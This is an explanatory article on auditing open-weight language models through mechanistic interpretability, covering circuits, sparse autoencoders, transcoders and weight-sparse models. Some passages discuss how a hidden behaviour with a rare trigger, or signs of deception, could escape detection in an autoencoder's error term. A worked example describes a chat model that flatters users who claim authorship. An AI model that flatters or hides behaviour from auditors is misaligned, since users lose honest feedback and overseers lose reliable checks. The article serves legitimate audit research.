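# Auditing open-weight models by the components behind a behaviour

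## What does it mean to explain a behaviour by a model's components?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Auditors check how a model behaves, most simply by sending it prompts and judging the replies. They can also look inside the network and try to identify the parts that produce a reply. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that looks for these parts, and it exists because nobody writes a model's abilities by hand. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms that result.

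What an auditor can examine depends on their access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data or code are public. API access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but not see or change its internals. White-box access lets an auditor read and change the model's weights, its activations (the numbers its parts produce on a given input) and its gradients (the rates at which the output responds to small changes inside the model). Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it.

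### One finding at four strengths

Suppose an auditor sends a model requests for help with crimes and the model refuses. The auditor can report this in four ways, each stronger than the one before. Here, "units" means whatever internal parts of the model the auditor names in the report.

- Behavioural: the model refuses on these prompts.
- Associational: these units are active when it refuses.
- Interventional: changing these units changes whether it refuses.
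- Mechanistic: these units compute the refusal in this way.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, also use refusal as their example. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual (what would have happened in the same case if something had been different). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. For an auditor, the practical difference between these claims is what each lets them expect on untested prompts.

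The behavioural claim supports a forecast only for more prompts of the same sort. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, show how limited such a forecast can be. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify strings of brackets. One possible rule was that a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and another was that its brackets are properly nested. Each training string satisfied both rules or neither. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the same kind. On strings such as "))((", where the numbers match but the nesting fails, some models followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few classified strings by the first bracket alone.

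An associational claim can help with such cases if the association also holds on the new inputs, as it mostly did in the bracket models. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads (parts that draw information from other positions in the input) whose pattern on familiar strings marked where the nesting broke down. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. But when the researchers switched these heads off, they found that the heads predicted the rule without causing it, and that some types had been working against it. This result comes from toy tasks and depends on having many models in which to check the prediction against the outcome, whereas an auditor usually has only one. Joshi and colleagues also cite probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) that fail when given a different kind of input.

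An interventional claim lets an auditor predict what the same change will do on similar prompts. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues would let the auditor say that intervening on these units changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the units are "the refusal mechanism" or that the effect will carry over to novel jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal). The bracket models support this caution, because the effect of switching off a head on familiar strings correlated only weakly with its effect on unfamiliar ones.

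The mechanistic claim implies the most. If one group of units detects certain words and another turns the detection into a refusal, then a harmful request without those words should get through, and the auditor can predict this before trying it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. The claim also implies that the units are necessary and that no other set does the same job. An auditor who has the weights can check necessity on a single prompt fairly easily, by changing one unit and running the prompt again, but ruling out every alternative set is much harder.

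Interpretability researchers often word their causal claims more strongly than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had language models annotate 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and 53.5% of the claims that received valid scores allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The share falls to 47% if habits such as writing "the circuit" are treated as harmless. The annotating models agreed with each other only moderately, and the study measures phrasing, not whether the findings are correct. Still, an auditor who reads "this head performs the task" should check which experiment supports the word "performs".

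### How a transformer turns text into an answer

The standard example of a mechanistic claim is about GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by current standards, but its basic layout is still a good guide to larger models.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. These scores are called logits. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials gives the probabilities. The difference between two logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes one token about 35 times as likely as the other.

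Between the input and the logits, the model keeps a long vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Each head and MLP block reads the current stream, computes a vector from it and adds that vector back to the stream.

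Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. A head computes a query at the position where it writes, and a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position, or the more it "attends" there. The head also computes a third vector, the value, at each of these positions. It sums the values in proportion to the weights and writes a transformed version of the sum into the stream. Training can therefore set which positions a head attends to separately from what it copies from them.

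An MLP block processes each position separately, using a layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's values at that position, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

Because every part only adds, the stream at the end is a plain sum:

final vector = starting vector + outputs of 144 heads + outputs of 12 MLP blocks

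The logit of a token is the dot product of this final vector, after a normalisation step, with a vector that belongs to the token. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits into 157 terms if the scale of the normalisation is held fixed. Comparing the terms for the two names shows how much each head or block raised the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John".

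These terms cover only direct effects. A head in layer 3 may contribute nothing directly to the logits but still determine which tokens a head in layer 9 attends to. Every component writes to the residual stream, which all later components read, so there are many possible routes. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, counts roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Tracing effects along these routes requires changing activations and observing the effects.

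A component is either an attention head or a whole MLP block, which are the coarse parts defined by the architecture. A unit is anything that an explanation names, which may be a component, a single neuron, or a feature. A feature is a direction in activation space that a separate model has learned to identify. A circuit is a small set of units, together with the connections between them, claimed to produce a behaviour. An explanation is sparse if it names few units relative to the number in the model.

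### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the model ranked the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Even this behavioural figure depends on the prompts and the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which reuses the task, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model ranked the right name above the other, but the right name's average probability was only 49%, so a stricter rule in the later paper could account for much of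 the gap.

A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads do roughly this. They found the heads by working backwards from the logits. For each head, they replaced its output along a given path with its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed. The heads fall into seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero, and the "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

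| Group | Heads | Where it acts | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | the position of the first "John", to the S-inhibition heads |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", just after the first "John" | a mark that the word before was "John", to the induction heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | the position of the first "John", to the S-inhibition heads |
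| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final "to" | a signal to avoid "John", to the name movers |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final "to" | the name "Mary", to the logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the final "to" | a push against the name it attends to, to the logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final "to" | little, until the name movers are off; then mostly a name, to the logits |

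The duplicate-token heads and the induction heads produce the same result in different ways. A duplicate-token head attends directly from the second "John" to the first. An induction head attends to the word after the first "John", which it can find only because a previous-token head has copied information about "John" to that position. In other settings, induction heads use this mechanism to continue a repeated phrase. Here the rest of the circuit uses their output as a pointer, so a head's best-known role may not be its role in the behaviour under audit.

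The S-inhibition heads carry the pointer to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the name movers. The pointer has two parts, one for the place to avoid and one for the name to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by splicing in activations from altered sentences. Reversing the place signal lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit on average. Reversing only the name signal lowered the difference to 1.77. The model therefore relies more on where the repeated name stood than on which name it was.

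The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy that name. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed other names through the heads' output weights. The name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence is weaker for other parts of the circuit. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have blurry attention patterns, and the researchers say they are speculating when they suggest that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions. They were surprised to find backup heads. When they switched off all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads copied the name instead.

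How sparse the explanation is depends on what is counted. The circuit includes 26 of 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position, because most of these heads matter at just one position in the sentence. The explanation also leaves out the MLP blocks. The researchers kept these running throughout, including when they switched off the other heads and found that the circuit retained 87% of the logit difference. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first pushed the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads depend on computation that the explanation does not describe.

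An auditor can use the circuit to predict when the model will fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause more mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong answer, "John", rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the rise. They concede that one could have found these prompts without the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern outside their analysis. The circuit predicted an increase in errors but not its size, and as described it does not explain why the model still got three-quarters of the prompts right.

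Evidence about a single head supports a much weaker claim. Joshi and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which replacing the activation of head 9.6, one of the name movers, shifts the output towards the wrong name. This would show that the head matters on the tested prompts. It would not show that the head is the mechanism for the task, because other paths may exist and the result may not hold on every similar prompt.

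Wang and colleagues found a circuit through a long series of manual experiments, but programs can now do much of the search. Khadka trained one on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small and applied it to seven others. After a short further training run, it returned circuits of 290 to 700 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. For the behaviours with published circuits, it recovered nearly all the components that earlier researchers had named. Khadka automated only the search, so researchers still have to interpret what each component computes to turn an interventional claim into a mechanistic one.

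### Behaviours, capabilities and tendencies

An auditor may want to find the mechanism behind a behaviour, a capability or a tendency. A behaviour is what the model does on given inputs, such as answering "Mary". A capability is what it can do under some prompt or after some adjustment, even if it has never done so in a test. A tendency is what it does by default when the prompt leaves several responses open. If a model declines a thousand requests for malware, that is a behaviour, and the auditor can't tell from the replies alone whether the model is unable to write malware or is able to but declines by default.

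Knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour matters because a model can reach the right answer by an unexpected method. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model passes every test that uses anglers' photographs but should fail on a fish in the sea. They also cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a circular scale, as on a clock face, using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and someone who checked the model for the method people use would have looked for the wrong one.

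Failed prompts prove little about what a model is unable to do. A model's abilities come from training and no one specifies them, so auditors have no list to check the model against, and a test that draws no dangerous answer may have used the wrong prompt. If an auditor could find the mechanism for a task inside the model, that would be evidence of the ability even if the model never displays it. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the field's aims include extracting knowledge that a model holds but doesn't state, and predicting when a model will acquire a particular ability.

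To say that a model has a tendency is to make a claim about situations beyond the test, which requires the kind of forecast that failed for the bracket models. Two models with the same test record may have different defaults, and the difference may appear only in use. The review lists predicting how models act in unseen situations, and monitoring them for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour, among the field's goals. It said in 2025 that the field still had a long way to go on most of its goals. For example, the indirect-object circuit is a detailed account of one narrow behaviour on sentences from 15 templates, but an auditor who asks about a tendency needs an account that also holds for inputs outside any template.

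## Which parts of a model can an explanation name?

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small consists of 26 attention heads and includes nothing inside the MLP blocks, although the model fails at the task without those blocks. This gap comes from using attention heads as the unit of explanation. Anyone looking for the parts behind a behaviour first has to decide what counts as a part, and this decision determines how precise the answer can be, how much work it takes to find and which computation it leaves out.

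### Heads, MLP blocks and neurons

The architecture defines a model's attention heads and MLP blocks, so an auditor doesn't have to search for them. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP block. That makes 1,056 components, few enough to switch off one at a time.

However, a component may not correspond to a single job. A head can do different things on different text, as the induction heads in GPT-2 small do. Several heads can also share one job, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) when they decomposed the attention layers of a small model. The problem is worse for MLP blocks. Each block in Llama 3.1 8B contains 14,336 neurons, so an auditor who reports that layer 20's MLP block matters has narrowed the search but explained very little.

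Neurons are the next finer unit, and they too are already part of the model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 of them. Researchers guess what a neuron does from the text on which its activation is most extreme, but this text often has no common theme. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 30 whose activation is strongly positive on the English word "it" and strongly negative on Russian nouns and pronouns, such as the words for "person" and "who". If a report names this neuron, the reader still doesn't know which of its roles matters for the behaviour.

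### Superposition

One hypothesis for why neurons have such mixed meanings is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that spans many neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary model approximates a much larger, untangled network in which few parts connect.

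A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose a model stores three concepts there, along directions 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the next layer correctly reads A as present and the other two as absent. If A and B are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the next layer reads both A and B at half strength.

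The arrangement therefore works as long as concepts rarely occur together, and most concepts are absent from most text. With thousands of dimensions, there is room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles, and the concepts interfere less with each other. In the two-dimensional example, an auditor who inspects each coordinate separately would see the first change with A, B and C, and the second with B and C. Each coordinate mixes concepts, even though the model stores each concept as a separate direction.

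If the hypothesis holds for large models, studying single neurons will not recover the concepts. Researchers who accepted it therefore stopped treating the neuron as the natural unit and began to look for the directions.

### Directions

A direction is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the activation. An auditor who has labelled examples of a concept can easily find a direction for it by training a probe on them. Researchers have traced refusal in open chat models largely to a single direction. Such a finding shows where the model represents something, but not which heads and neurons write it there or which ones use it. The auditor also finds only the concepts they thought to label.

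In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) search for directions without using labels. A model's activations along a typical direction roughly follow a bell curve, but a concept that occurs in few contexts should produce many values near zero and a few large ones. Independent component analysis, a statistical method from the 1990s, looks for the directions that depart most from the bell curve. Liu and Han ran it on a million activations per layer from GPT-2 small and two open-weight models of about two billion parameters. The standard version reached a stable solution for only 2 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and their improved version did so for 10. The resulting directions were competitive at picking out labelled concepts with those from methods that need much more compute. But the method returns at most one direction per dimension, so it must miss some concepts if a layer holds more concepts than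 dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find more directions than there are dimensions. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that takes an activation x from one place in the model and tries to rebuild it from a few learned directions, called features. It works in three steps:

code: f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

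error: e = x − x̂

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so the code f contains a positive number for each active feature and zero for the rest. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is one feature's direction, and the reconstruction adds up the active directions, each weighted by its entry in f. The b terms are learned constants. Training makes the reconstruction error small while keeping f sparse, either by penalizing the size of f or by keeping only its largest few entries.

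Take the three directions from the superposition example, use them for both the encoder and the decoder, and let b_pre be zero and b_enc be −0.2 for every feature. For the activation x = (0.9, 0.3), the encoder gives:

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | After adding −0.2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.19 | −0.39 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.71 | −0.91 | 0 |

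The reconstruction is 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0) and the error is (0.2, 0.3). An auditor can now describe the activation simply as "feature A is active at 0.7", but this leaves out the error, whose squared length is about 14% of x's.

Training SAEs takes a lot of data, storage and computation. Liu and Han cite the figures for Gemma Scope, a set of hundreds of SAEs that Google trained for its Gemma 2 models, with tens of millions of features in total. Each SAE needed 4 to 16 billion tokens of text, the saved activations took up roughly 20 pebibytes (about 20 million gigabytes), and the project used more than 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. Anyone can download Gemma Scope, and similar sets exist for some Llama and Qwen models. If a model has no public set, the auditor has to train SAEs or work without them.

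Learned features also have problems. Arora and colleagues point to splitting, where one concept is divided among several narrower features, and absorption, where a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a narrower one activates instead. A feature for "names of cities" that doesn't activate on "Paris" would mislead an auditor who relied on it. Whether people label features correctly is a separate question, which belongs with the other evidence about what a unit represents.

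### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point but not the step that produced it. A transcoder has nearly the same design, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it can stand in for the block. It approximates the work of thousands of neurons with a few active features. Each feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another, so an auditor can trace a chain of features from one layer to the next.

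Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. This shortens the chains of features, because one feature can replace similar features that would otherwise recur in successive layers.

Like SAEs, both kinds have to be trained for each model and leave an error. They also replace only the MLP blocks, and Gao and colleagues note that circuits built from cross-layer transcoders do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. A transcoder can also predict the right output using a different computation from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model built from logical operations, where the true computation is known. The transcoders matched the toy model's behaviour but turned computations with several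 steps into sums of one-step computations. A match in behaviour therefore does not establish that a transcoder describes the model's computation correctly, though a toy model cannot show how often transcoders misdescribe language models in this way.

### What the error means for an audit

The auditor can deal with the error term in two ways. The first is to keep it, so that the features and the error add up to exactly the original activation and the model's behaviour doesn't change. Some of that behaviour may then depend on the error, which nobody has named. In the example above, suppose a later neuron takes the second coordinate as its input. That input is 0.3, all of it from the error. If the neuron triggers the behaviour under audit, the auditor can't tell from the list of active features.

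The other way is to drop the error and run the model on the reconstruction alone, but the auditor is then studying a different and usually worse model. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. The resulting model predicted text no better than GPT-4 did after 10% of its training computation.

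The error matters most when an auditor hopes to show that something is absent. SAE training minimises the average error over a large body of text. A direction that matters on only a few unusual prompts adds little to that average, so training doesn't force the SAE to give it a feature. A hidden behaviour with a rare trigger could be one such case. If an auditor searches the features for signs of deception and finds none, the error could still contain some, so the auditor should also report how much of the behaviour depends on the error. In circuits made of SAE features, researchers can at least make this dependence visible by treating the error as a candidate for inclusion alongside the features, as Arora and colleagues did.

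### Neurons against features

The case for SAEs rests partly on the belief that circuits made of neurons are too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt is the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the behaviour metric is the logit of the correct verb form ("have") minus that of the wrong one ("has"). A second prompt switches the subject between singular and plural, so that the other verb form is correct. The simplest of the four sentence patterns is just "The parents", and the harder ones put another noun or a clause near the subject.

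For each pattern, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to score how much each unit contributes to the metric. They took the highest-scoring units as the circuit and tested it on 40 held-out pairs. Faithfulness is the share of the metric that remains when all units outside the circuit are held at their average values, and should be 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the units in the circuit are held at their averages instead, and should be 0. The researchers repeated this with larger and smaller circuits and with different kinds of unit.

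Two of these kinds are easy to confuse. In Llama, an MLP block first turns its input x into 14,336 activations, one per neuron, and then uses another matrix, the down-projection, to turn them into the 4,096 numbers that it adds to the residual stream:

activations: h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

output: m = W_down h

Here SiLU is a fixed non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs treated the entries of the output m as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the entries of h, before the projection. Combining this choice with an established scoring method called Integrated Gradients made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

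They hypothesise that the entries of h form a privileged basis. The non-linear function and the multiplication act on each entry separately, so the architecture makes each one a distinct unit. This is not true of the entries of m. The down-projection spreads the effect of one active neuron over the whole output, as thousands of small changes in m. The scores are consistent with this hypothesis. They are more unequal for h than for m, so a few top units carry more of the total effect. The top entries of m are also mostly in the last two layers, whereas the top neurons are spread through the model.

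SAE features still had a small lead under Integrated Gradients, but it disappeared when the researchers switched to RelP, a scoring method that needs one backward pass through the model where their version of Integrated Gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on a par with SAE features. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because the same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two units. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller one, circuits were again about 100 times smaller with h than with m.

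To see whether neuron circuits make sense to a reader, the researchers asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Earlier researchers had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same six categories in another model. Reducing or reversing the activations of the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Only the "state" group had no effect on the model's top answer. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

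This weakens the argument that an auditor needs SAEs to get small circuits. Much of SAEs' apparent advantage came from comparing them with the wrong set of neurons. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and Arora and colleagues ask that new methods for learning features be compared with neurons as a baseline. SAEs may still be useful, because the experiment measured how many units a circuit needs, and a small circuit can still consist of units with mixed meanings. For example, the neuron for "it" and the Russian words is the highest-scoring one in the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", at the position just before the verb. An auditor could reasonably start with neurons and turn to features when the neurons' meanings stay unclear.

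A circuit of MLP neurons also includes no attention heads, whereas the indirect-object circuit leaves out MLP neurons. The held-out sentences follow the same patterns as the training sentences, so they don't test whether the circuit works on other patterns. The researchers had to keep about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

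### Models trained to have few weights

Neurons, directions and features all describe activations, which exist only while the model processes an input. The weights persist between inputs and determine what the model does with each one, which makes them attractive to explain. But in an ordinary model, almost every neuron connects to almost every entry of the residual stream, so a single weight means little on its own.

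Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed this difficulty by training small transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that could do the task with all other units fixed at their average values. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models that predict code equally well.

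Some circuits are small enough to describe completely. The one that closes a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string.

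Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation was therefore useful for predicting a failure on prompts unlike those used to find it, which is what an auditor would want from a mechanistic claim.

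A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Because the method requires special training, an auditor cannot apply it to a model that already exists. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this requirement a downside that the team accepts because it makes the circuits so clean. The team also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in a sparse model then changed the ordinary model's answer as well, but the researchers call these results preliminary.

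Small, readable circuits can also be wrong. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on two-layer models with up to 1.3 million nonzero weights and then checked the circuits against the full models. One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. When Drori replaced the right answers with nonsensical ones ("is" for male names and "when" for female names), the search still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy, though it needed about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real task. In other circuits, units had different meanings than in the full model.

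Drori also trained circuits on sentences with one male and one female name, where the model had to pick the pronoun for the first name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits failed completely because they picked the opposite of the second name's gender instead of using the first name. Drori blames the search algorithm rather than the sparse training. Most of these tests set the removed units to zero. Gao and colleagues used averages instead, which Drori suspects would have given more faithful but larger circuits.

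*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines when a single weight matters, rather than studying circuits. The researchers set one weight to zero, collect the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". For the rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule holds must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text and pass again on new text.

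By this test, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a reliable rule in the model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% did in one of Drori's sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. So even in models designed to be readable, most nonzero weights lack a reliable rule. Some of them may have a role that a rule about nearby tokens cannot express. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

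### Taking apart the weights of an ordinary model

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, start from a model trained in the normal way. They split each weight matrix W into a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A piece uvᵀ acts on an activation x by multiplying u by the dot product of v and x, so it reads one direction and writes another. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. An extra term holds whatever the pieces miss, so the total always equals the original weights.

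Many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, and training has to find a useful one. It favours sets in which only a few pieces are needed on any given input, and a second network learns to predict which ones. The rest should be removable in any combination without changing the output. Testing different combinations matters because pieces can cancel out. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, so they would both appear unused in a test that only removed them together, although removing either one alone would change the output. During training, the method therefore also searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

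The researchers applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 active pieces. The model uses 205 of them on average at each position in the text. The method also covers attention layers, because they too consist of weight matrices, and some of the pieces span several heads. The researchers also used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emoticons.

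The explanation is far from complete. The model predicts text almost as well as before when all the pieces are in place, but with only those the method marks as needed on each input, it does about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training. The pieces also withstand only a weak attack. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the output probabilities differ from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps the divergence is 25, more than a third of what results from deleting all the weight matrices. This is far from perfect resistance, though Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance would not be desirable.

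Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their pieces with transcoders on the same model. When each method was trained on its usual goal, the pieces lost less accuracy for a given number of active units. This clear lead disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same goal, although the transcoders then did worse when tested on a different goal. The main obstacle for an auditor is size, since Llama 3.1 8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model they took apart.

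## How are candidate components found?

Whatever units an auditor chooses, the search for the ones behind a behaviour starts with a behaviour metric and a contrast pair. Khadka describes the usual workflow, which is to choose a behaviour, collect prompts that elicit it, and fix a metric for how strongly the model shows it. A contrast pair is two nearly identical prompts, only one of which calls for the behaviour. The candidates are the units that differ between the two prompts and whose difference affects the metric.

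### An easy case: one answer token

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a multiple-choice task. One prompt contains the statement that a box is brown, the question of what colour a box is, and the options gray, black, white and brown, labelled A to D. The right answer is the single token "D". An auditor can make the counterpart by swapping the second and fourth options, which makes "B" the right answer. The behaviour metric is the logit of "D" minus the logit of "B", which should be positive on the original prompt and negative on the counterpart.

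The choice of counterpart determines what the search can find. Both of these prompts require the model to interpret the question and select "brown", so units that do only this have similar activations on both, and the search misses them. It finds units that depend on the position of the right answer. If the auditor keeps the order and changes the letters instead, the search finds units that depend on the letter. Mueller and colleagues therefore say that the counterpart and the metric largely define the task.

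The model must also be able to do the task. GPT-2 small answers only 6% of these questions correctly, so an auditor would find no mechanism in it for answering them. The auditor should also hold back some pairs for testing, because a set of units that fits the pairs used in the search may not fit others. The benchmark provides 110 multiple-choice examples for finding circuits, 50 for adjusting the method and 100 for testing. For the indirect-object task, half of the test sentences use names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data.

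### A hard case: flattery

Suppose a chat model praises weak poems more when the user claims to have written them. A contrast pair is easy to think of, such as the same poem introduced with "I wrote this poem" and with "I found this poem". The metric is harder to define, because the model can flatter in many ways and no single token marks a response as flattering.

The auditor could choose two continuations, such as "This is a wonderful poem" and "This is an uneven poem", and use the difference between their log-probabilities as the metric. The log-probability of a continuation is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so the two should be about equally long. Say the values are −9 and −11 when the user is the author, and −10 and −9 when the user is not. The metric is then 2 on the original prompt and −1 on the counterpart, and the auditor searches for the components that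 produce this gap of 3. The metric takes little compute and works with gradient-based methods, but it would miss a model that flatters by leaving out criticism.

Alternatively, the auditor could let the model write full replies and have a classifier rate how flattering they are. This is closer to the behaviour being audited, but every measurement requires generating whole replies, the ratings vary from sample to sample, and ordinary gradients can't pass through the choice of each token. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) avoided the last problem with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each reply. They used a judge's ratings of refusals to find which weight changes made in training a chat model were responsible for its refusals.

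A sensible compromise is to check the chosen continuations against the classifier, then search with them. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) follows this order for anchoring, where a number mentioned earlier pulls the model's estimate towards it. The paper confirms that its metric tracks the behaviour before using it to look for components. For flattery, the auditor would check that prompts scoring high on the metric also produce replies the classifier rates as flattering. The held-back pairs should include essays, business plans and code as well as poems, and the claims of authorship should be worded in different ways. Otherwise units that detect only the words "I wrote" could pass the test.

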